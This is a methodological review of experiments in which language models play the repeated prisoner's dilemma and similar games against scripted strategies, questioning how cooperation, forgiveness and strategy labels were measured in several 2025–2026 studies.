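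*SODE* (2026) uses opponents that respond to the agent's moves, some generous and some extortionate. It measures the difference in how often the agent cooperates with each kind, and how far the agent's cooperation falls after an opponent exploits it. The first measure is zero for any agent that treats both kinds alike, including one that always cooperates or always defects.

### Two policies behind one average

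Each point on a response curve is an average over many games, so it may not match the play in any one of them. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) reports an example from preparatory work for a study of steering a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. Chojnacki had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, play 250 games of up to 50 rounds against opponents that defected at random with a set probability. The moves were two investment projects, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars instead of the usual points.

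Mixtral's defection rate rose with the opponent's and levelled off once the opponent defected in about 40% of rounds. An S-shaped curve fitted the results loosely. But when the opponent never defected, the games fell into two groups, with Mixtral defecting in about 20% of rounds in one and about 80% in the other. If the groups were equally large, the average would be 50%, a rate typical of neither. Against this opponent, defecting in 20% of rounds earns 5.40 dollars per round, and defecting in 80% earns 6.60.

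For comparison, Chojnacki ran WSLS against the same kind of opponent. When the opponent never defected, WSLS defected at the same rate in every game, as any deterministic rule must. When the opponent defected occasionally, the rate varied from game to game, because an early defection by the opponent could start a long run of defection by WSLS and a later one could end it. The variation shrank as the opponent defected more, and when the opponent always defected (*p* = 0), WSLS alternated between cooperating and defecting. Varied results against a random opponent therefore don't prove that an agent has two policies. ALLC makes the same moves in every game, so varied results against it are much better evidence.

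Chojnacki attributes the split to temperature. He had set it at only 0.1, which should make replies nearly deterministic, and the instructions and the opponent's moves were identical across these games. But the log also contains the agent's own moves, so one unusual early choice changes every later prompt. Game length may also have contributed. Mixtral often opened with defections and then switched to cooperation, so a short game could show a high defection rate because it ended before the switch.

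The prompt is another possible cause. Chojnacki adapted it from *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), which assigned GPT-3.5 roles such as a ruthless trader or a selfless philanthropist and found that the roles changed how much it cooperated. Chojnacki's version assigns no role but still tells the model to make choices "consistent with the role outlined earlier". Mixtral may have inferred different roles in different games.

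In later experiments with smaller models, Chojnacki wrote the history himself. Each prompt contained one of the 64 possible three-round histories and asked for a move in the fourth round. This controls the agent's past moves as well as the opponent's and makes every history the same length, though the model is continuing a game it didn't play. Averaged over all 64 histories, Gemma-2B defected with probability 0.55 and Llama 3 8B with probability 0.7.

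### Matching moves to named strategies

An agent's cooperation rate does not reliably show which rule it follows. At *p* = 1/2, for instance, tit-for-tat and WSLS both cooperate in about half of all rounds. Fontana and colleagues therefore compared each model's sequence of moves with those that coded strategies would have produced against the same opponent.

Suppose the opponent plays C, C, D, C, D, C (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the agent plays C, C, C, D, D, D. The table shows how well five strategies match the agent's moves.

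| Strategy | Moves against this opponent | Rounds that match |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | C C C D D D | 6 of 6 |
| TFT | C C C D C D | 5 of 6 |
| WSLS | C C C D D C | 5 of 6 |
| ALLC | C C C C C C | 3 of 6 |
| ALLD | D D D D D D | 3 of 6 |

GRIM fits best, but only the sixth round separates it from WSLS. Such close matches between strategies are rarer over many long games. Fontana and colleagues used the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which models the games as coming from a mixture of strategies and estimates the mixture that makes the observed moves most likely. GRIM was the best fit for Llama 3 at every value of *p*. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best fit changed from GRIM to ALLC when *p* passed 0.6.

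The strategy a model is matched to depends on which strategies are on the list. No strategy in Fontana and colleagues' list behaves like GRIM with one opponent and like ALLC with another that also defects now and then, so Llama 2 was probably following a rule that wasn't listed. For example, it would fit if a player cooperated whenever the opponent had cooperated in at least seven of the last ten rounds. After the first ten rounds, such a player cooperates about 5% of the time at *p* = 0.4, 65% at *p* = 0.7 and 99% at *p* = 0.9, which is close to the S-shape that Fontana and colleagues found. This rule is only an illustration of how one unlisted strategy could be given two different names.

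The strategy names also affect the claim that the models were "nicer than humans". Fontana and colleagues compared the models with people in earlier experiments, who tend to play something close to ALLD when conditions discourage cooperation. Under those conditions the models matched GRIM, which Fontana and colleagues count as more cooperative. But at *p* = 0.2 GRIM cooperates in an average of 1.25 rounds out of 100, so it differs from ALLD in little more than the first round. The claim has better support at high values of *p*, where Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 matched ALLC and people tend to play tit-for-tat or GRIM.

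*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that language models generally cooperated more than people over 100 rounds. The difference was largest when opponents changed during the game. When the opponent stayed the same, people cooperated more and the models slightly less. The comparison is descriptive, because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical tests.

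Another way to identify an agent's strategy is to train a classifier on players whose rule is known. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, generated 10,000 ten-round games in which ALLC, ALLD, TFT or WSLS played a random opponent, sometimes with a 5% chance of error in each move. They trained a neural network to identify the strategy from the sequence of moves, and it was correct on 98.4% of test games. They then combined the network with hand-written rules and applied both to games between language-model agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. They kept the 81% of players' records with a confidence score of at least 0.9.

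A random opponent works well for training such a classifier because it soon creates situations where the strategies act differently. If it cooperates half the time, ALLC and tit-for-tat make the same ten moves only when it cooperates in all of the first nine rounds, which again has a probability of 1 in 512. Games between language models often lack this variety. In a fully cooperative game, ALLC, tit-for-tat and WSLS all fit perfectly. About a quarter of the records that Huynh and colleagues kept fitted more than one strategy.

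They counted each of these records once for every strategy it fitted. With that method, fully cooperative games would appear to contain equal shares of ALLC, TFT and WSLS. The fairly even split they report (29% ALLC, 26% ALLD, 21% TFT and 24% WSLS) may therefore overstate how varied the models' strategies were. GRIM isn't one of the four options, so an agent that plays it is either labelled as another strategy or left out of the analysis. The 98.4% accuracy applies only to players that follow one of the four rules, apart from occasional errors, which a language model may not do.

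### One defection, followed by cooperation

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used an opponent that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine, to see whether a model would trust it again. The payoffs were 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The most capable model tested was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced.

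GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it earned 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 72. The opponent's moves depend only on the round number, so defecting is always the best response, and the highest possible score is 95. Against ALLC, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 80 out of a possible 100. Its regret was thus 5 points against the opponent that defected once and 20 against ALLC.

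The same moves would have scored poorly against an opponent that reacts. For example, a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection behaves like Akata and colleagues' opponent for the first two rounds if the agent cooperates in the first. GPT-4's nine defections would have earned only 50 points against it, while steady cooperation would have earned 72. In the second round, GPT-4 had no evidence of which opponent it was facing. From the fourth round, it had evidence that its defections were going unanswered, so continuing to defect made sense. A player that acted on this evidence would have made the same moves as one that never forgives.

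Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the unit of payment and the cover story, but GPT-4 still tended not to forgive. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against such an opponent. When they told it that the other player might make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the defection. That information makes a single defection weaker evidence of hostility, but it could also have been a hint that forgiveness was expected.

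GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when the experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue. An agent that plans ahead would have defected against ALLC in round ten. GRIM fits GPT-4's play against ALLC, ALLD and the one-time defector, and also fits GPT-4o's answers in Pal and colleagues' later study. The agent seems to have followed a simple rule when the prompt didn't describe the opponent's behaviour, and to have exploited the opponent when it did.

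### An opponent that takes turns

Akata and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gave GPT-4 10 points and its opponent 7, and the other reversed these amounts. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns getting the higher score, so the scripted opponent alternated between the options, starting with the one that gave GPT-4 10 points.

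GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. It matched the opponent in five of the ten rounds and scored 50 points, but would have scored 85 by following the pattern. This result is easier to interpret than its play in the prisoner's dilemma. When the opponent chose its own favourite, matching it would have given both players more points, so neither selfishness nor kindness explains GPT-4's choice. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain it either, since matching doesn't harm the opponent.

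When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards, and from the third when they presented the game as one between two other players. When they asked it to make a prediction before each of its own moves, it began to alternate in round five. As a result, it matched the opponent in eight rounds out of ten and its score rose to 71.

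## Twenty-five models against a battery of scripted strategies

The experiments described so far each tested only a few models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and the prisoner's dilemma. The models differed little in the coordination games, where players mostly need to make matching choices. In games where a player's own score conflicts with the group's, they cooperated between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the time. The study dates from April 2026, and developers have since replaced its leading models.

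Each prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds. The prompt announces this, gives the current round number and includes the complete log. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for the two moves, and the software draws a new pair of letters for each game. The opponents are 13 scripts: ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and these seven:

- Generous TFT plays tit-for-tat but lets 10% of defections pass.
- Suspicious TFT defects first and then copies the agent's last move.
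- Reverse TFT defects first and then does the opposite of the agent's last move.
- Mirror copies the agent's last move, which makes it nearly the same as TFT.
- Anti-mirror does the opposite of the agent's last move.
- Gradual punishes defections with longer and longer runs of its own.
- Soft majority cooperates if the agent has cooperated in more than half of the rounds so far.

One of Affonso's two reasons for using scripts is that every model then faces the same opponent, or at least the same rule. A difference between two models therefore can't come from the opponent adapting to them.

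The other reason is that scripts can serve as reference points for comparing the models. Affonso scored each player's written reasoning by the words it contained and mapped which players wrote alike. The scripts don't write anything, so he gave them template sentences such as "I will cooperate". When he grouped the players by similarity, the first division separated all the scripts from all the language models, probably because of the template sentences more than strategy. Scripts work better as reference points for moves, because anyone can calculate what a known rule would have done in the same games.

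### How the opponents affect the average

The 1.5% and 71.5% are averages over ten games, although a summary figure in the study labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar worth visiting only if it isn't crowded. It isn't obvious what cooperation means in the bar game.

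Even in the prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation isn't always better for both players. In the version Affonso calls harsh, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Against TFT, an agent earns 34 points by cooperating nine times and then defecting, but 38 by cooperating once and then alternating between defection and cooperation.

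The mix of opponents matters more. The table shows how a player that always follows TFT would fare against the 13 scripts in ten rounds, assuming that mirror, anti-mirror and soft majority open with cooperation. The third column counts the opponent's defections in the first nine rounds, since the player can't respond to a defection in the tenth.

| Script | TFT player's cooperation rate | Defections to answer | Does forgiving them pay? |
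|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS, generous TFT, mirror, gradual, soft majority | 100% | 0 | – |
| Anti-mirror | 60% | 4 | No |
| RANDOM | 55% | 4.5 on average | No |
| Suspicious TFT | 50% | 5 | Yes |
| Reverse TFT | 50% | 5 | No |
| ALLD | 10% | 9 | No |

The simple reciprocator would cooperate in about 79% of prisoner's dilemma rounds across all 13 scripts. With the same rule, it would cooperate in 100% of rounds if it faced only ALLC, TFT and GRIM, and in 38% if it faced only ALLD, RANDOM and suspicious TFT. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate in the study, 71.5%, which is below the reciprocator's 79%, though the two figures cover different sets of games. A rate of about 70% is therefore compatible with a player that cooperates readily with cooperators and hardly at all with anyone else.

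This matters more because the 25 models did not all face the same opponents. Nine of the more capable models, including four Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripts. They played one game for each combination of script and game, so Claude Opus 4.6 played GRIM in the standard dilemma at most once. The other sixteen, mostly cheaper models, also played one another and copies of themselves, with five games planned for each combination. The number of cooperation games per model ranges from 56 to 90 in the first group and from 262 to 616 in the second. These ranges show that models within a group did not all complete the same schedule, so they probably faced different mixes of opponents as well.

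Affonso describes the spread from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% as a 48-fold divergence, but the model with the highest rate played only scripts, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. Among the nine models that played only scripts, rates run from 23.0% (GPT-5.3) to 71.5%, about a threefold difference. Among the other sixteen, they run from 1.5% to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash), about a 38-fold difference. These ratios depend heavily on the lowest rate. Varying GPT-5 Nano's rate alone within its confidence interval, 1.0% to 1.9%, would move the 48-fold figure anywhere from 38-fold to 72-fold.

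Affonso's comparison of Claude models also includes models from both groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated in 39.8% of rounds, about 32 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. He suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's opponents.

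The published counts allow a rough correction for differences in the opponents' behavior. Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round. After that, it cooperated 92.8% of the time when the opponent had just cooperated and 4.5% of the time when the opponent had just defected. If it had kept those rates but its opponents had cooperated only half the time, it would have cooperated in about 54% of rounds, and its gap with Haiku 4.5 would have fallen from 32 percentage points to 14. If Haiku 4.5 had instead faced opponents as cooperative as those Opus 4.6 faced, the gap would have been 19 points. Roughly half of the difference may therefore come from the opponents.

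The correction has a weakness because Haiku 4.5 provoked some of the hostility it met. A model that defects against TFT makes TFT defect in return. Separating the two effects would require running both models against the same scripts and comparing the results script by script.

### Reciprocation and forgiveness rates

The forgiveness rate, P(C|D), and the reciprocation rate, P(C|C), are less sensitive to the mix of opponents. The reciprocation rate is how often the agent cooperates after the opponent has cooperated. Affonso calculated both rates for every model from all its cooperation games. The last column of the table shows how often the opponent's previous move was a defection.

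| Model | Opponents | Overall cooperation | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate | Opponent had just defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scripts | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Scripts | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Scripts | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Scripts and models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Scripts and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
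| Llama 3.3 70B | Scripts and models | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Scripts and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 69% |

Some of the largest differences between models are probably not due to which opponents they faced. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even with an opponent that had just cooperated, so friendlier opponents would not have raised its average much. Between generations of OpenAI's small models, reciprocation fell from 67.2% in GPT-4o Mini to 10.5% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 12.5% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 83.6% in Gemini 3 Flash. These four Mini and Flash models all played against both scripts and other models.

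The opening figure in Affonso's study shows Opus 4.6 cooperating with a player that has just defected, but the model did this after only 8 of 179 defections.

Forgiving most of the defections in this battery wouldn't earn a player more points, so low forgiveness rates are less harsh than they look. The TFT player in the earlier table has to respond to 27.5 defections on average across the 13 scripts. A third of them come from ALLD, which will defect again whatever the player does. Another third come from reverse TFT and anti-mirror, which cooperate after the player defects, and a sixth come from RANDOM. The other 5 come from suspicious TFT, the only script against which forgiving a defection earns more points. Against it, the TFT player gets stuck in alternating defections and scores 25, while a player who overlooks the opening defection, cooperates through round nine and defects in round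 ten scores 29.

A perfect player would also forgive very little. Against the five scripts that defect without provocation, a player that knew their rules would meet an average of 15.5 defections and forgive one, the opening move of suspicious TFT, for a forgiveness rate of about 6%. Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% is close to that, so it isn't evidence of vindictiveness and may be good play.

The same rate can describe worse play by another model. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start, so TFT's defections against it are retaliation, and forgiving TFT would raise GPT-5 Nano's score. A forgiveness rate pooled over all opponents doesn't show whether a model is refusing to reward ALLD or refusing to make peace with TFT. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* defines forgiveness in the same way, so its figure has the same ambiguity.

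The forgiveness rate also doesn't account for the agent's own last move. Pal and colleagues inferred that Claude Sonnet 4 follows a rule of defecting only after being exploited. Against ALLD, a player following this rule would alternate between cooperation and defection, forgiving four of nine defections. Its forgiveness rate would be 44%, even though it never forgives an opponent that has just exploited it.

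### Reciprocators, grudge-holders and Llama 3.3

Affonso uses the two rates to sort models into types. A model that reciprocates more than 60% of the time and forgives less than 10% of the time is a strict reciprocator, which he likens to TFT. If it forgives less than 3% of the time, he calls it a grudge-holder and likens it to GRIM. He classifies Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders.

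TFT and GRIM both count as grudge-holders, because neither script ever cooperates right after the opponent defects, which gives both a forgiveness rate of zero. They differ only once the opponent returns to cooperation, and Affonso's reciprocation rate reflects this difference. Against the 13 scripts, TFT would reciprocate every time and GRIM about 81% of the time.

The reciprocation rate includes the last round, however, so a low rate does not prove a grudge. A player that follows TFT for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth has a rate of about 89%. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten, and without that round its rate would rise from 77.5% to around 87%.

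The counts are also small for the nine models that played only against scripts. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, so three choices separate a strict reciprocator from a grudge-holder. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 3 of 195 defections (1.5%), which makes it a grudge-holder by Affonso's threshold, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator. A direct test would use an opponent that defects once and then cooperates for several rounds, and would measure how long the agent takes to cooperate again.

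Llama 3.3 70B is the strangest case, because it cooperates more often after the opponent defects (22.2%) than after the opponent cooperates (14.3%). Affonso calls it anti-reciprocal and warns that opponents could learn to defect to make it cooperate. Pal and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same model. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and it cooperated in 49 of 50 trials after exploiting the other player, 28 of 50 after mutual defection, and fewer still after being exploited. Their questions concerned one game with no announced end, so the studies aren't strictly comparable.

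Pooling ten different games could also create an anti-reciprocal pattern where none exists. Suppose an agent ignores its opponent and cooperates 30% of the time in one game and 10% in another. It plays 100 rounds of each, and its opponent has just defected in 80 rounds of the first game and 40 of the second. After the opponent cooperates, the agent cooperates in 6 of 20 rounds in the first game and 6 of 60 in the second, or 15% overall. After the opponent defects, it cooperates in 24 of 80 and 4 of 40, or 23%. These figures are very close to Llama 3.3's. Calculating the rates separately for each game would show whether pooling caused Llama 3.3's pattern.

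### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso's prompts state when the game will end, so fear of retaliation is no reason to cooperate in round ten, the last round. Backward induction extends this argument to every earlier round and so predicts constant defection. That prediction applies only if players know when the game will end. An earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged models against it in a repeated dilemma with cooperation rates of 89% to 95%. The current version withdraws the comparison because its prompts never stated when the game would end.

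The table shows the share of cooperation games in which some of the models cooperated in a given round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 71% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 69% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 67% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 66% | 57% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 66% | 54% | 0% |

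Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of its 61 final rounds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of its 56, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Affonso compares this to a player building a reputation to exploit it at the end. That description fits, but the models may only have known that the opponent might retaliate and that round ten was the last. In the standard dilemma, that is enough to work out the best response to both TFT and GRIM, which is to cooperate nine times and then defect.

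Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round in 57% of games (41 of 72), which may reflect its opponents' behavior rather than indecision about whether to defect at the end. The TFT player from the earlier calculation, which ignores the round number, would cooperate in the last round in 73% of games, because some of the scripts have just defected and it returns the defection. Opus 4.6's cooperation drops most in round two, right after the hostile scripts first defect. It also declines between rounds five and nine, which plain tit-for-tat doesn't explain, but it doesn't fall any further in the last round.

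A later experiment with friendlier scripts supports this reading. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against either a generous script, which always rewards cooperation and is lenient about defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while staying ahead on points. They also varied the opponent's stated reputation and facial expressions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of every game against the generous script, compared with 59% of last rounds in Affonso's mixed battery. Against the extortionate script, models generally defected at the end.

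GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round against the generous script. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round when the prompt gave the generous opponent a good reputation. This contrasts surprisingly with Affonso's result of zero and suggests that last-round defection is not a fixed trait of the Gemini 3 models. A good reputation may affect whether the model treats the opponent as worth cooperating with, even though it can't affect what the opponent will do after the game is over.

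### Valuing cooperation or ignoring the end

Affonso proposes that the Claude models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", pursuing it for its own sake even when they lose points by doing so. He cites their written reasoning, which refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. However, de Melo and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation rather than an account of how it chose. Affonso also concedes that the models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

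The alternative requires even less than this wording implies. Defecting in the last round takes only one step of reasoning, not the whole chain that backward induction requires. Pal and colleagues note that it gives the higher payoff whatever the agent believes about its opponent. To cooperate in round ten by mistake, a model only has to keep following its existing rule and ignore the round number.

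Some models do appear to play this way. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. The models gave more when the prompt described the game as indefinite rather than finite, but their contributions didn't drop in the last round, even when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game and don't work out what their position in it implies. These are small, older models, and their behaviour shows only that the alternative is a real possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in a control game that de Melo and colleagues designed so that cooperation always earns more, which makes a general failure to read the payoffs unlikely. However, the control doesn't test whether the model uses the round number.

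An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by using ALLC and stating in the prompt that the other player will cooperate in all ten rounds, whatever the agent does. Defecting then earns more points from the first round, and the agent doesn't have to count rounds to see it. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake should still cooperate and accept 30 points instead of 50. An agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation, and overlooks that retaliation is impossible after the last round, should defect throughout.

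Affonso's results with ALLC don't settle this, because he didn't tell the models their opponent's rule. The leading Claude models cooperated with ALLC in every round of the standard dilemma, but before the last round they may have done so to avoid retaliation. GPT-4 also cooperated with ALLC throughout in Akata and colleagues' experiment, but it defected in every round when they told it how a mostly cooperative opponent would play. If a Claude model also defected throughout when told that its opponent was ALLC, its last-round cooperation with TFT would look like a failure to use the round number. If it kept cooperating, the terminal-value explanation would be much stronger, provided it wasn't also told that the other player was a program with no interest in points.

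## Tournaments against classical strategies, and a change of strategy in mid-game

Affonso gave each model a list of scripts to play and recorded its moves. In a tournament, the scripts also play one another, and the organiser ranks all the entrants by score. An agent's rank therefore depends partly on games it did not play. Adding a script that the agent scores well against can lower its rank if other entrants score higher against that script.

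### One agent in two fields

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. It enters two tournaments, each with three scripts. Every pair plays one ten-round game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives each entrant's expected total.

| Entrant | Field of TFT, GRIM and ALLD | Field of ALLC, RANDOM and ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 73 (1st) | 63.5 (3rd) |
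| ALLD | 42 (last) | 94 (1st) |
| TFT | 66 | – |
| GRIM | 66 | – |
| RANDOM | – | 67.5 (2nd) |
| ALLC | – | 42 (last) |

The agent follows the same rule in both tournaments and scores 9 against ALLD in each. It drops to third in the second tournament, behind ALLD and RANDOM, which chooses its moves by coin toss. They finish ahead because ALLD scores 50 against ALLC and 30 against RANDOM, and RANDOM scores 40 against ALLC. The agent's regret against each script doesn't depend on the other entrants. It is 0 against TFT and GRIM, 1 against ALLD, 7.5 against RANDOM and 18 against ALLC.

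In *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) point out that no strategy can do best against every opponent, since the best play against ALLD starts with defection and the best play against GRIM starts with cooperation. They also ran evolutionary competitions, in which a strategy's score in one generation determines how many copies of it play in the next. ALLD won a single tournament among all 32 deterministic rules that use only the last round, but it lost its lead in the evolutionary version because the strategies it exploited soon died out.

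Even tit-for-tat owes some of its reputation to the opponents it faced. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. A more elaborate relative, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so a different set of random numbers could have given Axelrod a different winner. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Borufsen's program came 16th, ahead of tit-for-tat and every other original entry. Training algorithms had produced most of the leading programs.

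Knight and colleagues also checked Axelrod's finding that an entrant's scores against five of the programs accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall scores. In the replays, scores against the same five accounted for 96%. A probe can thus use a few well-chosen scripts in place of a whole field, although a different field might need a different five.

### Seven tournaments with language models

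Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in evolutionary tournaments alongside classical strategies. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten scripts and two language models. Every player met every other in each of five phases. After each round, a match had a set 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, and the models were given this probability in the prompt. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and four used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh added Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the scripts. Developers have since replaced all five models.

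The models made 31,949 moves, 12,355 of them in the seventh tournament, where 12 of the 20 starting players were language models. About two thirds of the models' moves in that tournament therefore came from games between different models (cross-play) or copies of one model (self-play), which are difficult to interpret.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models are "highly competitive", mainly because they nearly always survived to the last phase, but survival was not a demanding test. To set the next phase's population, the software multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result, and then adjusted the total back to 24. Before that adjustment, a strategy with two copies lost one only if it scored more than 13% below average, and gained one only if it scored at least 12% above. In the 25% tournament with the newer models,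 no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium, but it may only mean that all the scores stayed within that range.

The models did less well when ranked by points per move. Across the six tournaments with 12 strategies, the OpenAI models placed between sixth and eighth and the Gemini models between fourth and ninth. Nine of these twelve placings were in the bottom half. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, a script called Bayesian did best. It keeps probabilities for only four rules (TFT, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD) and plays the best response to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini ended with three and Gemini with two.

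Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so a difference of one copy may be due to chance. When they repeated the 10% tournament and put a RANDOM player back in at each phase, the order of the two models reversed, with three copies of Gemini and two of GPT-4o mini. In their discussion, they give this result as four to two, which doesn't match their population table. They also say GPT-3.5's population fell in the 25% tournament, but the table shows no change.

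### The chance that the game ends

The most informative part of the study is its comparison of three probabilities that a match ends after each round. Steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat when that probability is below one third, and to GRIM when it is below one half. An agent should therefore cooperate with both in the 10% and 25% tournaments. In the 75% tournament, it should open with defection, because defecting throughout averages 5.33 points per match against either script, while cooperating throughout averages 4.

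Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of rounds when the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, in 77% when it was 25%, and in 2% when it was 75%. GPT-4o mini's rates were 88%, 87% and 96%. Payne and Alloui-Cros see Gemini as adapting to the conditions and GPT-4o mini as failing to. The results at 75% support them, since Gemini changed its play when the best response changed and GPT-4o mini didn't. The results at 25% are less clear, because cooperation was still the best response to the reciprocating scripts, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better play.

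GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% cooperation also has a simpler explanation than growing trust. Matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so three moves in four were opening moves, and GPT-4o mini opened with cooperation. It had only six chances to respond to a defection, and it retaliated five times. Those retaliations contradict Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of its strategy at the 75% termination probability as "pure, unconditional cooperation".

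Gemini ended that tournament with 16 of the 24 places, and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, held the other eight. The field also helped Gemini here because it contained no ALLD script, which would have made the same move as Gemini about 98% of the time and presumably done about as well. Constant defection was enough to win at 75%, so the better evidence of skill is that the same model mostly cooperated when matches were longer.

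### A Prober that rewards forgiveness

Researchers use the names of scripts loosely, so a table of opponents can mislead a reader who knows the standard rules. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a script called Prober that opens with cooperation, defection and cooperation. Prober then plays tit-for-tat if the opponent does not retaliate, and defects for the rest of the match if the opponent does. In Mathieu and Delahaye's definition, which the software library Axelrod-Python also uses, Prober opens with defection and then cooperates twice. It defects for the rest of the match if the opponent cooperates in both the second and third rounds, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat.

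The usual Prober looks for players it can exploit, while the other version cooperates with them. The table shows what two simple agents would score against each version in ten rounds.

| Agent | Usual Prober | Payne and Alloui-Cros's Prober |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 6 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29 | 14 |

A forgiving model would gain from one version and lose heavily to the other. With two Probers among 24 players, the difference probably has little effect on the overall ranking, but it would matter a lot in a study that reported the score against each script.

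Payne and Alloui-Cros also give "Tit for Two Tats" as another name for Prober. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Tit for Two Tats is a separate strategy that defects only after two defections in a row. Under the encyclopedia's formula, generous tit-for-tat would forgive a third of defections at these payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros's version forgives a tenth, as Affonso's does. The remaining scripts follow the standard definitions closely.

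### Fingerprints that change with the opponents

Payne and Alloui-Cros summarise each model's style in a "strategic fingerprint", its cooperation rate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table gives the rates for the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending.

| Model and field | Both cooperated | Model was exploited | Model exploited the other | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
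| GPT-4o mini, ten scripts | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, RANDOM put back each phase | 99% | 23% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly language models | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten scripts | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, RANDOM put back each phase | 99% | 11% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly language models | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
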